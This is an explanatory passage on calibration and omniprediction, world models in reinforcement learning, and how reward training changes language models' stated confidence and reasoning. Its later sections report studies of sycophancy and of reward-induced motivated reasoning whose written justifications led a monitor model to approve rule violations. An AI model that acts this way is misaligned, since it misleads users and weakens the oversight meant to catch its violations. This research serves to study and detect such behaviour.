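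The result fails for some losses that aren't convex. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that covers those too and requires less than multicalibration. The predictor must be calibrated overall and multiaccurate, meaning its errors average nearly zero when weighted by any function in a chosen class. But the designer has to build that class from both the users' possible losses and the rules, so she needs some idea of which goals to expect. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends the definition to quantities such as water levels, for which the predictor outputs several summary figures instead of one probability.

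### Cheaper promises

Calibration becomes much harder when there are many possible outcomes. A model that sorts skin lesions into seven types assigns each lesion seven probabilities. To be fully calibrated, the model's probabilities must match the actual frequencies of the types among all lesions that get the same seven numbers, and few lesions share them. The data needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

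Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, observed that a hospital doesn't need all of this if it only chooses between a few treatments. They call a predictor decision-calibrated if anyone choosing between at most K actions can use its predictions to calculate their average loss correctly. Such a user can't do better by following a decision rule designed for someone else's losses. The amount of data needed grows only as a power of K and of the number of outcomes.

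Their algorithm corrects an existing predictor. It divides the predictions into K regions, one for each action, choosing the division with the largest average errors. It then shifts the predictions in each region by the average error there and repeats. Each round reduces the predictor's squared error, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to K/ε², where ε is the error allowed.

On a set of skin-lesion images, predictions from a network with about 90% accuracy greatly underestimated a hospital's losses. After recalibration, the predicted losses almost matched the real ones. Zhao and colleagues also tried 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, and the gap between predicted and real losses shrank within about five rounds. The decisions improved only slightly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, recalibration still helped with 1,000 categories, but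 it helped less, needed more rounds and overfitted more easily. In these tests, recalibration mainly improved estimates of losses, which is useful to a hospital that has to budget for mistakes. The guarantee applies to averages over many patients, not to any one patient. A predictor that gives every patient the overall frequencies also meets this guarantee, so Zhao and colleagues require that recalibration doesn't make the predictions less accurate.

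U-calibration is an even weaker requirement. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a forecaster who makes T forecasts in a row, with no assumption about how the events arise. Her U-calibration error is the largest regret that any user with bounded utilities could have from acting on her forecasts instead of acting every time on the event's overall frequency. Every user's losses form a proper score, and every proper score is an average over thresholds. It is therefore enough to check users with a single threshold, because the worst of these has at least half the largest regret.

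A forecaster can be U-calibrated but badly calibrated. Suppose 100 wet days are followed by 100 dry ones, and each forecast is the fraction of days so far that were wet. During the dry spell the forecasts fall from about 100% to 50% and average 69%, although it never rains. A user who acts when the forecast is at least 80% acts needlessly on about 25 dry days and loses 0.8 each time, or 20 in total. If she had known only that it rains on half of all days, she would never have acted, and would have lost 0.2 on each of the 100 wet days, which is also 20. The two losses are equal for every other threshold too.

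This low standard is easier to reach. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm draws each forecast at random from a range around the past frequency, and the range narrows over time. Halfway through 10,000 days, about nine forecasts in ten are within 3 percentage points of that frequency. The randomness is necessary because an opponent who could predict the forecasts could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The algorithm sets the range so that a user with any given threshold acts exactly as often as if she were running a good learning algorithm herself. But it doesn't use current weather conditions, so it can't warn anyone about a particular storm.

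During the dry spell, a user who kept records would notice that rain forecasts between 50% and 99% were always followed by sunshine, and would start doing the opposite of what she would do if she trusted them. Only calibration ensures that no user can gain this way. Kleinberg and colleagues think this matters most when an opponent controls the events, and doubt it matters much for the weather. That seems right for someone who only wants to do as well as the best fixed action, but a forecaster who wants people to read her numbers as credences still has to be calibrated.

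### The price in data and computation

The table compares how total error grows with the number of forecasts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The figures for calibration and multicalibration come from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026).

| Target | What a user is promised | Total error after T forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration | She does as well as with the best fixed action | T^0.5 |
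| Omniprediction | She does as well as with the best rule in the class | T^0.5 |
| Calibration | She can take each forecast at face value | between T^0.544 and slightly less than T^0.667 |
| Multicalibration | She can also do so within each group | T^0.667 |

A forecaster can serve many goals with an error of about T^0.5 after T forecasts, roughly the same as if it had trained for a single known score, so serving many goals needn't make learning slower. Guaranteeing calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, does make learning slower, with an error of about T^0.667. After 10,000 forecasts, T^0.5 is 100 and T^0.667 is about 460.

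The same gap appears when learning from a fixed set of examples. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give methods that need about 1/ε³ examples for a multicalibration error of ε, and about 1/ε² for omniprediction. At an error of 0.01, that is a million examples against ten thousand, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither rate can be substantially improved. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025), Gibbs and Tibshirani show that even calibration combined with multiaccuracy needs more data than omniprediction does. Multicalibration helped researchers discover omnipredictors, but building them that way takes more data than necessary.

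Earlier methods reached these rates by randomising their predictions, except for Gibbs and Tibshirani's omnipredictor, which works only for proper losses. The best earlier methods without randomness needed about 1/ε⁶ examples for multicalibration. To see how randomness helps, suppose half of all patients are of a type that never falls ill and half are of a type that always does. A predictor gives each healthy patient a risk of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and a risk of 2/3 otherwise. It swaps these probabilities for patients who always fall ill. Exactly a third of the patients with a prediction of 1/3 fall ill, as do two thirds of those with a prediction of 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But two identical patients can get different predictions. If the designer instead gives every patient of the same type the same one of these two numbers, the calibration error is at least 1/6.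 Noarov and Roth avoid giving identical patients different predictions by estimating a range for each type of case from the data. Common types get narrow ranges, so randomness could change their predictions only slightly. For rare types, drawing one random prediction and keeping it does little harm.

Adding groups costs little data. Noarov and Roth's method for multicalibration needs about

(1/ε + ln G)/ε²

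examples for G groups. With ε at 0.01 and constants ignored, going from a thousand groups to a million raises the number by only about 6%. Computation is a more serious obstacle. Even measuring a predictor's multicalibration error can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, for classes in which finding the best-fitting rule is easy. Decision calibration has a similar weakness. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that it is computationally inefficient even for users with only two actions, and Zhao and colleagues made their search practical by replacing sharp boundaries between regions with smooth ones.

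A learner with limited time therefore still has to choose which groups and rules to check, and it will usually pick the ones its users care about. If it never checks the wind, it can keep predicting 40% every day and pass every other test. But within the groups it does check, users' losses don't affect the predictions, so users with opposite goals can rely on the same numbers.

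## How do reinforcement learners keep their models of the world accurate?

Reinforcement learners keep their models of the world accurate by training them to predict what happens, and by not letting the pursuit of reward change the predicted probabilities. Goals can still affect accuracy indirectly, because they determine what the learner experiences and, in some designs, which features of the world its model represents.

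A reinforcement learner looks for a policy that brings the highest total reward over a series of actions. The value of a situation is the total reward the learner can expect from then on under a given policy. Some learners also have a world model, which predicts how the situation will change after each action and lets them test plans without carrying them out.

### Assuming that things went well

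*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes control as inference, a method in which goals affect the learner's inferences. The learner assumes it has acted optimally and infers which actions it probably took. Each step counts as optimal with probability e^r, where r is the reward and is never above zero.

If every action has a predictable result, the most probable plan is the one with the highest reward, as it should be. The trouble starts when chance is involved. Suppose a gamble pays 0 or −2 with equal chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it paid 0, given that the step counted as optimal, is

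0.5e⁰ / (0.5e⁰ + 0.5e⁻²) = 0.5/0.568 = 88%.

The 0.568 is the overall probability that the gamble counts as optimal, and the method uses its logarithm, −0.57, as the gamble's value. The learner will therefore prefer the gamble to a sure −0.8, although the gamble pays −1 on average. It would prefer the gamble even if the bad outcome were much worse. If the gamble paid 0 or −100, its value would be ln 0.5, or −0.69, which is still higher than −0.8.

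This is the same distortion as in the forecaster whose errors counted more when a flood came. Here the weights are e⁰ and e⁻², which multiply the odds of the good outcome by 7.4. The 88% is calculated on the assumption that things went well, but someone deciding whether to gamble needs to know how likely they are to go well.

Levine explains that the method is optimistic because it in effect lets the learner choose the outcome as well as the action, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. If the learner chooses an 88% chance of 0, the gamble's average reward is −0.24. The penalty, which *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) calls the dynamics divergence, is 0.33, and subtracting it gives −0.57. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the same mistake as assuming that the next situation will "conspire" to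 bring about good outcomes.

The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and adjust only the policy. Let Q(a) be the expected reward of action a under the true probabilities, and π(a) the probability that the policy chooses it. The learner then maximises

Σ π(a)[Q(a) − ln π(a)],

where the logarithm favours policies that keep some variety in their actions. The best policy makes π(a) proportional to e^Q(a). The gamble now has a Q of −1, so the learner takes the sure −0.8 on 55% of occasions, compared with 44% before. In longer tasks, it values each action at the immediate reward plus the average value of what follows, instead of letting the best possible outcome dominate.

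Other approximations can bring the optimism back. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that if the approximation is free to change the environment's probabilities, they shift towards high-value situations. The remedy of holding these probabilities fixed also assumes that the learner already has them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds that the standard framework has a further shortcoming when the learner still has to discover how its environment works, and offers a modified version called K-learning.

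### Goals written as predictions

Active inference treats actions as ways of making predictions come true, and it represents goals as predictions too. An animal "predicts" a body temperature of 37°C. If it senses a lower one, it can revise the prediction or shiver until it warms to 37°C. Perception and action thus both reduce the gap between what the animal predicts and what it senses.

One objection is that this hides the separation between beliefs and goals without removing it. Suppose the animal gives a 95% probability to being at 37°C and 5% to being at 35°C, and its temperature sense is right 90% of the time. If it senses 35°C and the 95% is an ordinary credence, Bayes' rule leaves it 68% confident that it is at 37°C, and it may not shiver. To survive, it needs an accurate belief that it is cold and a "prediction" of warmth that evidence of cold cannot correct, which means the prediction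 functions as a utility.

Defenders can accept this and still claim an advantage. In common versions of the theory, the agent uses its preferred probabilities only for future observations, when it compares plans, and handles present observations by ordinary updating. It scores a plan by the average logarithm of the preferred probabilities, plus the information it expects to gain. If the preferred probabilities are proportional to e^r, the gamble scores −1 relative to an outcome with no loss, and the optimism disappears. Reward and information are also in the same units, so the agent has a reason to explore without a separate bonus. This is a good defence of the theory as a way to unify perception and action. But it works because evidence revises the agent's beliefs and not its preferred probabilities, so the separation described in the objection remains.

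### What trains each part

Learners that treat rewards as a separate signal have to send it to the right place. The table compares three designs.

| Design | What trains the predictor | What trains the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | Errors in predicting value | Whether actions turn out better than predicted |
| Dreamer | Errors in predicting observations and rewards | Total reward in imagined experience |
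| MuZero | Errors in predicting rewards, values and the search's choices | The choices made by a search through the model |

In an actor-critic learner, the actor is the policy and the critic predicts value. Engineers often let both use one representation, a compressed description of what the learner observes, so both training signals change the same parameters. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates the conflict between these signals with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to distinguish good parts from defective ones. The critic also needs information about how many parts are left, because that affects how much reward is still to come.

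Garcin and colleagues then gave the actor and the critic separate representations. In one set of video games, the critic's representation contained more than four times as much information as the shared one about which situations follow which, while the actor's contained 96% less than the shared one. The critic still influenced the actor, whose updates depend on the critic's estimates. A separate critic tended to bias those updates in ways that made its own task easier, which changed what the learner explored. Some training methods that improved the critic's predictions could keep the policy from becoming optimal.

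Dreamer has a full world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version of Dreamer, in which the model compresses each observation and predicts how the compressed description will change. The model learns by reconstructing the observation and predicting the reward. The policy trains on 16-step sequences generated by the model, but the policy's training signal does not change the model.

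A world model of this kind could lower its prediction error by describing the world so crudely that nothing is hard to predict. Dreamer trains its descriptions to be predictable, but it gives this objective a tenth of the weight of the others and stops applying it while the error is small. Dreamer also learns to reconstruct its inputs from the descriptions, which keeps them detailed. Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals on 14 tasks and found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Errors in predicting rewards and values also shape the descriptions, so the task has some influence on what the model represents.

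*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model without reconstructing its observations. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), the model starts from a real situation, runs forward several steps, and learns to predict the rewards the learner received, the estimated value of each situation, and the actions that a search preferred. The search tries out sequences of actions in the model, beginning with those the policy favours.

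### Accurate models and useful models

Designers have a good reason to consider dropping reconstruction. A learner trains its world model to be accurate but uses it to get reward, and more accuracy does not always bring more reward. Lambert and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). If a robot's model wrongly shows a gap in a solid wall, the robot may drive into the wall every time, even if the model has no other errors. But a model that is wrong about the whole next room may do no harm if the robot never goes there. Planning also tends to favor plans that look good because of the model's errors, which is the problem double Q-learning addresses. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of possible solutions, notes that a model's predictive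 accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions it leads to.

Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner with limited capacity should spend it on what planning needs. They call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both models produce the same updated values. For each policy, the update is

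new value = r + Σ P(s′)v(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, P(s′) is the probability that the model gives to the next situation s′, and v(s′) is the value of that situation.

Suppose a van leaving a depot goes to the harbour half the time and to the market otherwise, while a simple model predicts that it always goes to the station. If the harbour is worth 10, the market 0 and the station 5, the simple model and an accurate one both give an average of 5. They are value equivalent, although the simple model is always wrong about where the van goes. If the harbour's value then falls to 4, the correct average is 2, but the simple model still gives 5.

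Training for value can produce accurate beliefs, but only if the goals are varied enough, because a wider range of goals leaves less room for such errors. A learner that had to correctly estimate the chances of reaching the harbour, the market and the station, each as a separate goal, would need the true probabilities. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) shows more generally that the values a learner assigns under a rich enough set of goals determine the environment's probabilities, even if the learner never trained a world model. In a related result, *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers a world model from an agent's policy and goals.

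### Unfamiliar policies

MuZero usually trains for one goal, and He and colleagues tested how accurate its model becomes. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted total reward almost perfectly over short sequences of actions, but their errors grew over longer ones, even for the policy that had collected the training data. Errors were also larger for sequences that this policy rarely chose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

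He and colleagues then let the search run without the policy's suggestions, replacing learned values with the results of random play inside the model. In the spacecraft task and Breakout, the search failed completely. The policy's suggestions helped partly by keeping the search to actions whose results the model predicted well. MuZero can therefore perform well with a model that is accurate mainly near its current behaviour, but this model predicts the results of very different behaviour poorly. The experiments covered three environments without randomness, so they don't show how other designs would perform.

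Another problem is that MuZero's training method favours models that leave out uncertainty. The method compares one outcome drawn from the model with one outcome from the world. Suppose the next situation is worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability. If the model has the right probabilities, half of these comparisons are between 10 and 0, and the average squared gap is 50. If the model always predicts a situation worth 5, the average squared gap is only 25.

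Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that this is a general flaw when the model itself involves chance. They correct it by drawing at least two outcomes from the model and subtracting the variance of their values. In the example that variance is 25, so after the correction the accurate model also scores 25.

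MuZero uses the same comparison to learn values, and there the correction is not enough. Even with a perfect model, the learner compares the good situation in the model with the bad one in the world half the time, and it ends up valuing both at 5. Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning each situation's value from what follows it. A model that predicts a single outcome avoids both problems, and the researchers prove that such a model is enough to predict values one step ahead. But it can't give the probability of each outcome, and models that include chance performed better in some environments.

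### When the model has the same goal as the policy

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the mismatch between the model's objective and the policy's by training both for one shared objective. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the best model for this objective is optimistic. Its probability for each course of events is the true probability multiplied by the total reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If a plan brings a total reward of 1 or 3 with equal chance, the model gives a reward of 3 a probability of 75%, so the plan seems to be worth 2.5 on average instead of 2.

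To keep this from misleading the policy, Eysenbach and colleagues change the rewards inside the model. With R for the total reward, p for the true probability of an outcome and q for the model's probability, the corrected reward in this one-step example is

ln R + ln(p/q).

The corrected value equals ln 2 for both outcomes, so the policy works with the logarithm of the true average. In longer tasks, the corrected total may be too low but can't be too high. In practice nobody knows p, the real probability of an event, so the method trains a classifier to tell real events from imagined ones and uses it to estimate p/q, where q is the event's probability under the model. The total is guaranteed not to be too high only if the classifier is as good as possible.

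The logarithm of the reward is essential. An earlier method called VMBPO also trained the model and policy together, but without this logarithm, and it can prefer a policy with a slightly lower average reward if the results vary much more. Eysenbach and colleagues protected the policy from the model's optimism but did not make the model accurate. (They found that the optimism can help with exploration.)

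### How the designs compare now

No design is best at every task. Hafner and colleagues reported that the third version of Dreamer beat MuZero on 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation. But TD-MPC2, a 2024 learner that also does without reconstruction, has done better than Dreamer at controlling simulated bodies. In *VIGOR* (2026), TD-MPC2 outperformed Dreamer on a range of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tests. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), it scored 595 to Dreamer's 372 on swinging up a two-part pendulum.

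These results don't show that reconstruction does harm. TD-MPC2 trains its model to predict the model's next internal description as well as rewards and values. It also plans before each action, whereas Dreamer acts directly from its policy. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) takes TD-MPC2's success as evidence for planning at the moment of decision, which requires more computation per action.

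Tests that change only the model's training give mixed results. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) removed reconstruction from a world model for robot tasks, and the policy improved less. LeWorldModel, another 2026 system, planned better without reconstruction. The first paper suggests the results differ because planning benefits from a compact description, while learning a policy and its values benefits from more detail. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), also on robots, found that a world model predicted value less accurately when value was all it predicted.

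A change of goal is a harder test of a learner's world model. A 2025 thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, argues that objective mismatch is often acceptable while a learner has a single task, but becomes critical when its environment changes. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, say that current world models usually learn representations tied to the training task. Their model predicts reward from only a few symbolic features of the situation, separately from reconstruction. It can then adapt without further experience to a new reward that depends on the same features.

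Training a world model for accuracy is not enough if its data come from a policy pursuing one goal. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested world models on new tasks that involved only familiar situations and actions, and a model failed at one of them, steering around a block. The paper points out that a policy with a goal tends to take particular actions in particular situations, so its data may not show what other actions would do there. One possible remedy is to mix data from several policies.

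Dreamer 4 separates learning about the world from pursuing goals more fully, by training the world model before it has a task. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap first train the model on videos and recorded actions. They then add a policy and a reward predictor to the same network, and the policy practises inside the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4, the training data were 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, with their keyboard and mouse actions but no rewards. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without practising in the real game.

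Rewards could not bias what the model learned from those videos, but the players' goals determined what the videos showed. The survey compares this method with the training of large language models, which also learn from a large body of human data before they learn from rewards. In a language model, though, the world model and the policy are the same model.

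## What does training on reward do to a language model's beliefs?

Training on reward tends to make a language model's confidence a poor guide to its accuracy, unless the reward includes a score for accuracy. It can also distort the model's written reasoning so that it supports whatever the trainers rewarded. It is less clear whether reward changes what the model internally estimates to be true.

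### From predicting text to earning rewards

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns from a large amount of text by predicting each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The logarithmic score used to grade these predictions is proper, meaning that the model does best by giving each token its actual probability of coming next. That probability can differ from the probability that the resulting statement is true. If 30% of the sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", the best prediction for "Sydney" is 30%, even though the capital is Canberra.

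In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers and receives a reward for each. The reward may depend on people's ratings or on an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. If the model gives the first answer with probability π, its expected reward for correctness is

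0.7π + 0.3(1 − π),

which is highest when π = 1. Training therefore pushes the model to give the first answer every time. Someone who reads the answer's probability as a credence will now see 100% instead of 70%. The network may still contain the 70% estimate, but its output probabilities now describe a policy.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers also encourages guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets more reward on average than "I don't know", which gets none, and the reward penalizes a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one.

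To find out what reward has changed, researchers have to distinguish a model's internal estimates from the confidence it states and the reasoning it writes. They measure internal estimates through the probabilities of the model's answers, or with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from the network's internal activity, such as whether an answer is correct. They test stated confidence by asking the model for a number and comparing it with how often the model is right. Written reasoning is harder to score, so people or other models judge it, or researchers check how it changes when the prompt contains a hint.

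### Calibration before and after

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave an early example of the problem. The pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so during post-training.

Later work connects this loss to the training objective. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B, treating answers with the same meaning as one answer. The pretrained version and a version that had learned to imitate good answers were better calibrated than one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the answers people preferred more likely and the ones they rejected less likely. It also trains for human approval without a proper score, although it isn't strictly reinforcement learning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

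Researchers often measure the problem by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct, among answers given with similar confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an error of 21% for GPT-4o, and 25% on medical questions for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after imitation training and DPO. Using a pretrained model's confidence as a guide cut these errors to 7% and 5%. The models in these studies are small or date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

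Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured a model's stated confidence before and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to make the answers uncertain. The table also shows the model's results on six other sets of questions. The bottom row shows the effect of a calibration reward, explained below.

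| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The reward for correctness lowered the model's calibration error on HotpotQA because the model got more questions right, not because it had become better at recognising its mistakes. On other tasks, the reward made calibration worse. The model's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The calibration errors Damani and colleagues found match those of a model that always claims to be 100% sure. On HotpotQA, where the model was right 63% of the time, always claiming this would give an error of exactly 0.37, and on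 the other tasks it would give 0.46.

The network still contained some of the missing information, but how much researchers found depended on where they looked. On HotpotQA, the model gave higher token probabilities to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time. A simple probe of the network's final layer managed only 55%. The token probabilities were still much too high overall, because the model usually reaches an answer during its reasoning and then gives high probability to the tokens that state it.

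The pretrained model's stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, even though pretrained models do well when researchers measure calibration from the answers themselves. Pretraining scores a model's predictions of text, including other people's remarks about how sure they are, but not the model's remarks about its own reliability.

### When the user has an opinion

People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can encourage sycophancy. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user stating a belief. For example, a model is sycophantic if it says that the capital of Australia is Canberra but switches to Sydney when the user claims to be fairly sure that it's Sydney. Agreement isn't sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer anyway.

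The switch could mean that the model has changed its estimate or only its answer. The estimate can reasonably change somewhat, since a user's opinion is evidence, but it shouldn't depend on whether agreement would please her.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used probes of models' internal states to predict, at the end of each sentence of reasoning, how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the user's wrong one. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probes did 15.2% better than methods that used only the written text, which the paper takes as evidence of an internal shift that readers could not see. In another model, Falcon-H1R, the text-only methods did 8.7% better, so sycophancy was visible in the text.

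This doesn't settle whether the Llama model's estimate of the truth changed. The probe tracked which answer the model leaned towards, and a network could lean towards an answer while still representing it as false. A more direct test would be to train a probe to recognise true statements in neutral text, then check whether its output changes when a user disagrees.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that probes could reliably separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic activity in two models, for both facts and opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy worked almost as well on the other, but in Llama 3.1 8B it did much worse. Such a signal would be useful for detecting sycophancy. It is consistent with the idea that only the model's answer shifts, but a real change in the model's estimate could also produce it.

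### Reasoning towards a rewarded conclusion

Motivated reasoning is arguing for a conclusion one already wants to reach (the next section discusses it in people). Howe and Carroll (*The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can produce it in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering.

Researchers trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. One copy was rewarded for complying with harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset. Two others chose between a safe option and a risky one, with one copy rewarded for each preference. The last two chose between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, again with one copy rewarded for each preference. Each dataset had about 300 examples, with roughly 60 kept for testing. In every round, the model wrote 16 answers to each training question, and training then made the best-scoring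 answer more likely and the worst-scoring one less likely. The models usually reached the maximum reward within ten rounds.

For the tests, Howe and Carroll added a "constitution" to the prompt, a list of principles contrary to the behavior that training had rewarded. All the models followed these principles less and less as training went on. In their reasoning, they increasingly misread the principles or played down their importance. One model justified taking a payoff immediately partly by writing that it might not need the money in a year. The safe and risky models' reasoning was biased in opposite directions, which suggests that the rewards caused the bias, rather than a preference the original model already had.

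Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated) and found steadily more motivated reasoning over training. To check these ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 examples from one setting. The two scores matched exactly on 27 examples and were within one point on 46.

The written excuses could also mislead another model. Developers often use small, cheap models to monitor larger ones, so Howe and Carroll used the original Llama model as a monitor. In some cases, it correctly flagged a violation when given only the final answer but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. These cases became more common during training in all five settings. When Gemini was the monitor, the reasoning misled it on at most 2 of 60 examples, however long the models had trained.

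These results are preliminary. Howe and Carroll trained only one small model, ran each experiment once and left many other runs unreported. All their training examples conflicted with the later instructions, which they admit is unrealistic. Outside HarmBench, they also used the main prompt to ask the model for its own view before it considered the principles, which may have encouraged excuses. When they simply told the models to follow the principles, the models complied more, but motivated reasoning still usually increased.

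*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) also studies motivated reasoning, by comparing a model's internal activity on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The pressure comes from the hint rather than from a conflict between training and instructions, so this is not a replication.

Howe and Carroll's experiment doesn't show that the models' beliefs changed either. A model could write an accurate record of biased reasoning or invent a justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Most of the questions were also about what to choose rather than what was true, so those questions had no correct credence to compare with the model's.

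### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to make the model state a confidence q in its answer and to subtract a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, and the second is smallest when the stated confidence equals p. Sacrificing accuracy for calibration therefore does not increase the model's expected reward. The table shows the expected rewards when the best available answer has a 70% chance of being correct.

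| What the model does | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the best answer and states 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gives the best answer and states 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| Gives an answer sure to be wrong and states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier penalty alone would favour deliberate mistakes, because a model can be perfectly calibrated about an answer it has made sure is wrong. The logarithmic score can cause the same problem even when a designer adds it to the reward for correctness. If the best answer has a 50% chance of being right, an honest report has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate mistake reported with zero confidence.

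On HotpotQA, the combined reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On other tasks, the error was still 0.21. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question from these tasks, the model's confidence in incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%.

The reward mattered more than telling the model to think about its uncertainty. A model trained only for correctness still had an error of 0.34 on HotpotQA when prompted to analyze its uncertainty, while the model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 without that analysis. A separate network trained to predict whether the first model was right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but it did somewhat worse on other tasks and required running two large models. So a designer can keep the two jobs apart within one network,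 as long as each output has a suitable score.

In maths, the combined reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Showing the model written examples of uncertainty analysis beforehand improved calibration further, but cut its accuracy on other kinds of question from 50.9% to 43.8%.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the combined reward. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) also develops the idea, rewarding a model for matching its stated uncertainty to a measure based on entropy, which is higher when the model's answers are more spread out. The combined reward requires someone to know which answers are correct, so it is harder to use for open questions or forecasts of the distant future.

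### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a predictor that would never train on the results of its answers.

The predictor would learn from data that distinguish what people say from what is true. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's claim that its product is safe would count as evidence that the company made the claim, and the predictor would separately estimate whether the product is safe. Similarly, if many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the predictor has to explain why they write it, and a common mistake is a better explanation than Australia having a second capital.

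Training would use a fixed set of data and aim at the credences that Bayes' rule gives. Developers could not reward or select a predictor based on what happened after people used its predictions. They could not even choose the version that proved most accurate in use, because a predictor can become more accurate by influencing events, as in the earlier example of a bank run. They could add later observations to the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary evidence.

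Separate code, with explicit rules that people can inspect, would handle any actions. Before installing a software update, for instance, this code would query the predictor for the probability that the update would cause harm, and stop if it was too high.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made a formal safety argument for the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

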